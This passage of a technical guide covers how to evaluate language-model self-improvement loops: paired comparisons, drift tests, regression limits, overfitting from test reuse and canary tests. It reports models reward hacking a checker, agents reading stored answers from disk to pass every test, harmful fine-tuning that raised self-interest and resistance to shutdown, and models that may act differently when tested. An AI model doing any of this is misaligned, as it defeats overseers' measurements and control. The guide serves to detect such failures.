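Held-out tasks show whether a gain extends beyond the training problems. But if the same checker scores both the training and held-out tasks, a model that has learned to fool it will do equally well on both. Scoring at least part of the held-out set more strictly, with hidden tests or human graders, can expose this reward hacking.

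The old and new models should attempt the same tasks, as in the stopping rule. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons. Suppose only the old model solves 3% of all tasks, and only the new model solves another 1%. Detecting that 2-point loss takes about 780 shared tasks, roughly half the number that each model would need without pairing. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

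### Tasks the loop never targets

Skills and safety behaviours outside the training set can change without affecting the target score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately caused such changes to test ways of detecting them. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The tests covered behaviour unrelated to medicine, such as whether the model would accept being shut down or seek more resources than its task required.

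Harmful advice made the models more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. Each kind of behaviour needs its own score, because the change was concentrated in a few kinds and an average over all the questions would have missed it.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A team should test both settings, especially if users can turn reasoning off.

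Kaplan also ran a *null test*, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and the team can call a new model's difference drift only if it exceeds that noise. Each question had six paraphrases, and Kaplan treated each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent observation. If answers to paraphrases of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, 180 prompts built from 30 questions provide about as much information as 51 independent ones.

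The experiment trained the models on deliberately harmful data rather than their own filtered output, so it is better evidence for how to test than for how much drift to expect. Tests of this kind miss any behaviour they don't cover and can fail if the model detects a test and acts differently.

### Variety among correct solutions

Pass@k at a large k and the number of different correct solutions can reveal a narrowing in the model's range of solutions that pass@1 doesn't measure. Suppose a sound method accounts for 5% of a model's correct solutions to a problem. A sample of 50 correct solutions will include it 92% of the time. If its share falls to 1%, that chance drops to about 40%. This decline would be hard to establish from one problem but clear across hundreds.

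The number of samples and the temperature must stay the same from round to round, since changing either also changes the measured variety. Only correct solutions should count, because otherwise a model could score well by producing varied but wrong answers. These measures don't detect when a model becomes less safe but still uses every solution method. They also can't distinguish useful variety from differences in wording unless the team compares the steps or equations.

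### Comparing with the original model as well

ReSI sets its limits relative to the original model because small losses against each predecessor add up. If mathematics gains three points per round and safety loses one, their average rises by one point per round, but after ten rounds safety is ten points lower.

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, proved this for loops in general. In their rule, a new version must beat the current one on average, and no category may fall more than a tolerance η below a reference level. If the reference is the current version, k updates can cost a category k × η. If it is the original, the true loss never exceeds

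η + 2ε,

where ε is the largest error in any estimated score. The number of rounds doesn't appear. The guarantee is loose, however: with six categories of 1,000 tasks each, their formula gives an ε of 5.6 points for a single decision at 95% confidence, so a tolerance of one point guarantees only that the true loss is below about 12.

In simulated loops where gains in some categories strongly conflicted with gains in others, checking each new model against the current version let a category fall more than 20 points below its starting score in 20% to 58% of runs. Checking against the original model instead let this happen in under 1% of runs.

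Hamm and Zhang also had a small language model rewrite its own prompt, without changing its weights. In 13 of 30 runs without protection for individual categories, the score for one category fell by more than 20 points at some stage, even though the average had risen. All these losses had disappeared by the final prompt. In a retraining loop, even a temporary loss matters because the weakened model generates the next training set.

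If each new model is compared only with the original, it can lose everything earlier rounds gained and still pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this policy for medical classifiers, along with one that compared each version with the last approved one. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure of accuracy by 2.5 points and raised another by 1.25, alternating between the two, so every pair of updates lowered both by 1.25 points. The policy that used the last approved version kept accepting these updates, allowing a gradual decline known in drug testing as *bio-creep*. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, and comparing only with the first version worked about as badly as approving everything.

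Feng and colleagues solve this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. This takes little compute in a loop of a few rounds if the team stores each model's result on every task. Hamm and Zhang's similar test compares each category with the best level it has reached. It protected past gains but also rejected more useful changes. ReSI's test is a sensible compromise for most loops. It requires a new model to improve on the previous one on the target task and to stay within set limits relative to the original model on everything else.

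The limits have to allow for noise. With a standard error of 1 point, as in the stopping rule's example, the team should accept a measured loss of no more than about 1.4 points to be 95% confident that the true loss is below 3 points. If it tests 20 categories for a decline at the 5% level, and performance has not changed in any of them, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the results are independent. A second test on new tasks can show whether a decline is real.

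### How repeated selection overfits a test set

Held-out scores become less reliable each time a team uses them to choose a model. Suppose a team saves four models in each of five rounds, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 70%. On 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 73.8% on average, and the team will report a gain even though all the models are equally accurate.

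Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three ways that testing can show a false gain. Choosing the best of several candidates favours lucky scores. Testing over many rounds makes a false gain by chance more likely. And when the results shape the next candidates, the loop gradually adapts to the test set. Using fresh test data in every round removes only the third problem.

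Most measurements of this selection problem come from loops that change prompts or software around a model, but the problem is the same when the weights change. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had models rewrite their own instructions and kept any version that scored higher. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

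Hiding the test items from the model helps, but not enough when the test set is small. In one of Hamm and Zhang's experiments, a set of 10 items per category overstated the gain by 6.8 points when the model saw its failures on those items, and by 4.6 points when it saw only failures on other items. With 40 items per category, the overstatement was about 1 point in both cases. A loop that trains on failures should therefore keep failed test tasks out of training. If a test task or a close copy of it enters the training set, the task has to be permanently removed from the test set.

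A stricter acceptance rule prevents many false gains but may not produce a much better final model. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared several rules over 30 rounds, using 200 validation examples. When they kept every change that scored higher, 45.59% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on a separate test. A statistical test designed to limit the share of harmful changes cut this to 2.78%. Averaged over six settings, the final gain was 24.8 points with the statistical test and 23.6 without it. Two stricter tests accepted almost nothing. Hu and Tang found no acceptance rule that beat keeping every higher-scoring change over whole runs.

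Overfitting to the test set is often milder than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) explains that the possible error grows with the square root of log k when k models are chosen independently of the test set, but can grow with the square root of k when earlier results guide the choice. Models from neighbouring rounds are usually similar, which reduces the risk because similar models tend to get the same questions right. If the 20 saved models share three quarters of the random variation in their scores, the false gain falls from 3.8 points to 1.9.

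### What fresh test sets cost

Collecting a new test set for every decision was once the only known safe approach, according to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), but it is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of examples needed for T rounds as

T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

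where ε is the permitted error in each score and δ is the chance that any score exceeds it. For ten rounds, errors of at most 2 points and 95% confidence, the total is about 75,000 tasks. Allowing 5 points lowers it to about 12,000.

Reusing one test set takes fewer tasks if the loop receives only a pass or fail result for each model. Hamm and Zhang's bound for that arrangement gives about 38,000 tasks for ten rounds at the 2-point level. Sun and colleagues tested the same idea over 200 rounds in which a language model proposed changes to a conventional classifier. Returning only pass or fail results and using a stricter test reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero. Final accuracy stayed within 0.04 points of the best competing method. Their evaluation sets held 2,000 or 10,000 examples, far more than most safety tests contain.

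These formulas assume the worst case, and few teams can meet their requirements. A practical alternative is to use a *working set* every round and keep a *reserve set* for two or three important decisions, such as whether to continue after the third round and whether to release the final model. With 2,000 tasks and an accuracy near 70%, the reserve score has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. *SGM* (2025) adds two precautions. The team should fix the candidate and the scoring rule before the confirming test, and the loop should have no way to change the evaluator. The team can also divide one error budget among the planned tests, for example 1% for each of five.

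If the reserve set is too small, real differences between models are hard to distinguish from chance. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, set aside 290 items to test a system of safety rules around existing models. For one model, wrongful refusals fell from 13.3% to 5.3%, but neither this nor any other difference was statistically significant. They had also corrected their judge partway through the project, so earlier scores were no longer comparable. When a judge changes, the team has to rescore the stored answers of the original and previous models.

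### Two loops that rejected most or some of their changes

Zhang and colleagues used a loop to improve *Veritas*, a system that writes programs to check other agents' work. The loop edited the system's instructions and surrounding software, not a model's weights. In each of 32 rounds, a program first rejected edits that could fit individual tasks, such as any that named a benchmark. The researchers then kept an edit only if it made the checkers agree better with official verdicts on validation tasks, which left four edits in total.

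The acceptance rule became stricter over time. Two edits passed in the first 11 rounds, when any average gain was enough as long as no benchmark became worse. Two more passed in the next 14 rounds, each for only one benchmark. The last seven rounds required a statistically significant gain and a confirmation run, and no edit passed. Some rejected edits may still have been useful, because one validation set had only 19 tasks, which is too few to detect a modest improvement. The results suggest that a team should expect to discard many rounds.

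Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that rewrote prompts for legal review and code assessment, again with fixed weights. A judge model had to approve each edit before the system applied it and reran the tests. In about 50 rounds, six approved edits lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, and the system reversed them. A retraining loop likewise needs to test the trained model and let the result override any earlier approval of the training examples.

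The judge also overfitted. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched 80% of their reference scores but only 51.9% of those for the full set of 54. A model had written most of the additional reference scores, so the drop may partly reflect a difference in labeling.

Wahi's most transferable precaution is the *canary*, a test case that no honest attempt can pass. If an agent passes one, the team should investigate the test before trusting any result. Some agents found stored answers on disk and scored 47 out of 47, even though one case had an impossible answer key. In a clean environment, the score dropped to 68.1%. Most of the paper's test sets had fewer than 20 cases and each score came from one run, so the paper is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

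Testing can also use most of the compute. In one of Wahi's rounds, proposing and judging an edit used about 15,000 tokens, while rerunning 100 test cases used about 45 million. Retraining takes additional compute that prompt editing doesn't, but a team should still run the checks that need little compute first.

### Choosing the next step

Returning to an earlier model undoes a fault only if the team also removes the training data that carried it. The team should therefore store each round's model, data, filter version and test results together.

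| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds more wrong examples among those accepted | A growing blind spot, or lucky passes on hard problems | Don't train yet. Fix the filter, recheck the examples and audit a new sample. |
| The filter's pass rate rises while independently checked accuracy stays flat or falls | Reward hacking | Return to the last model from before the exploit appeared. Remove the affected data and fix the filter. |
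| Accuracy rises on training problems but not on held-out ones | Overfitting to the training problems | Keep the previous model. Add new problems or stop. |
| The working-set score rises but the reserve-set score doesn't | Overfitting through repeated selection | Keep the earlier model unless a fresh test confirms the gain. Replace the working set. |
| Pass@1 rises while pass@k or the number of different solutions falls | Narrowing towards a few methods | Return to the previous model if the loss exceeds the limit. Add older solutions or sample more widely. |
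| An untargeted skill or safety score is close to the previous model's but well below the original's | Accumulated drift | Return to the last model within the limit. Add examples of the lost behaviour before trying again. |
| Easy tasks improve while hard ones get worse | Too many easy examples | Keep the previous model. Rebalance the data and set a separate limit for hard tasks. |
| Behaviour worsens only with reasoning turned off | Drift that reasoning conceals | Treat it as real drift. Return to the last model that passes in both settings. |
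| Accuracy and reward both fall sharply | Unstable training | Return to the model saved before the fall. Train for fewer steps or change the training settings. |
| The model passes a canary | Leaked answers or a faulty test | Discard the result, repair the test and rerun it on the old and new models. |
| Scores also change for an unchanged model | A new judge, different settings or noise | Restore the old conditions or score all the models again before deciding. |
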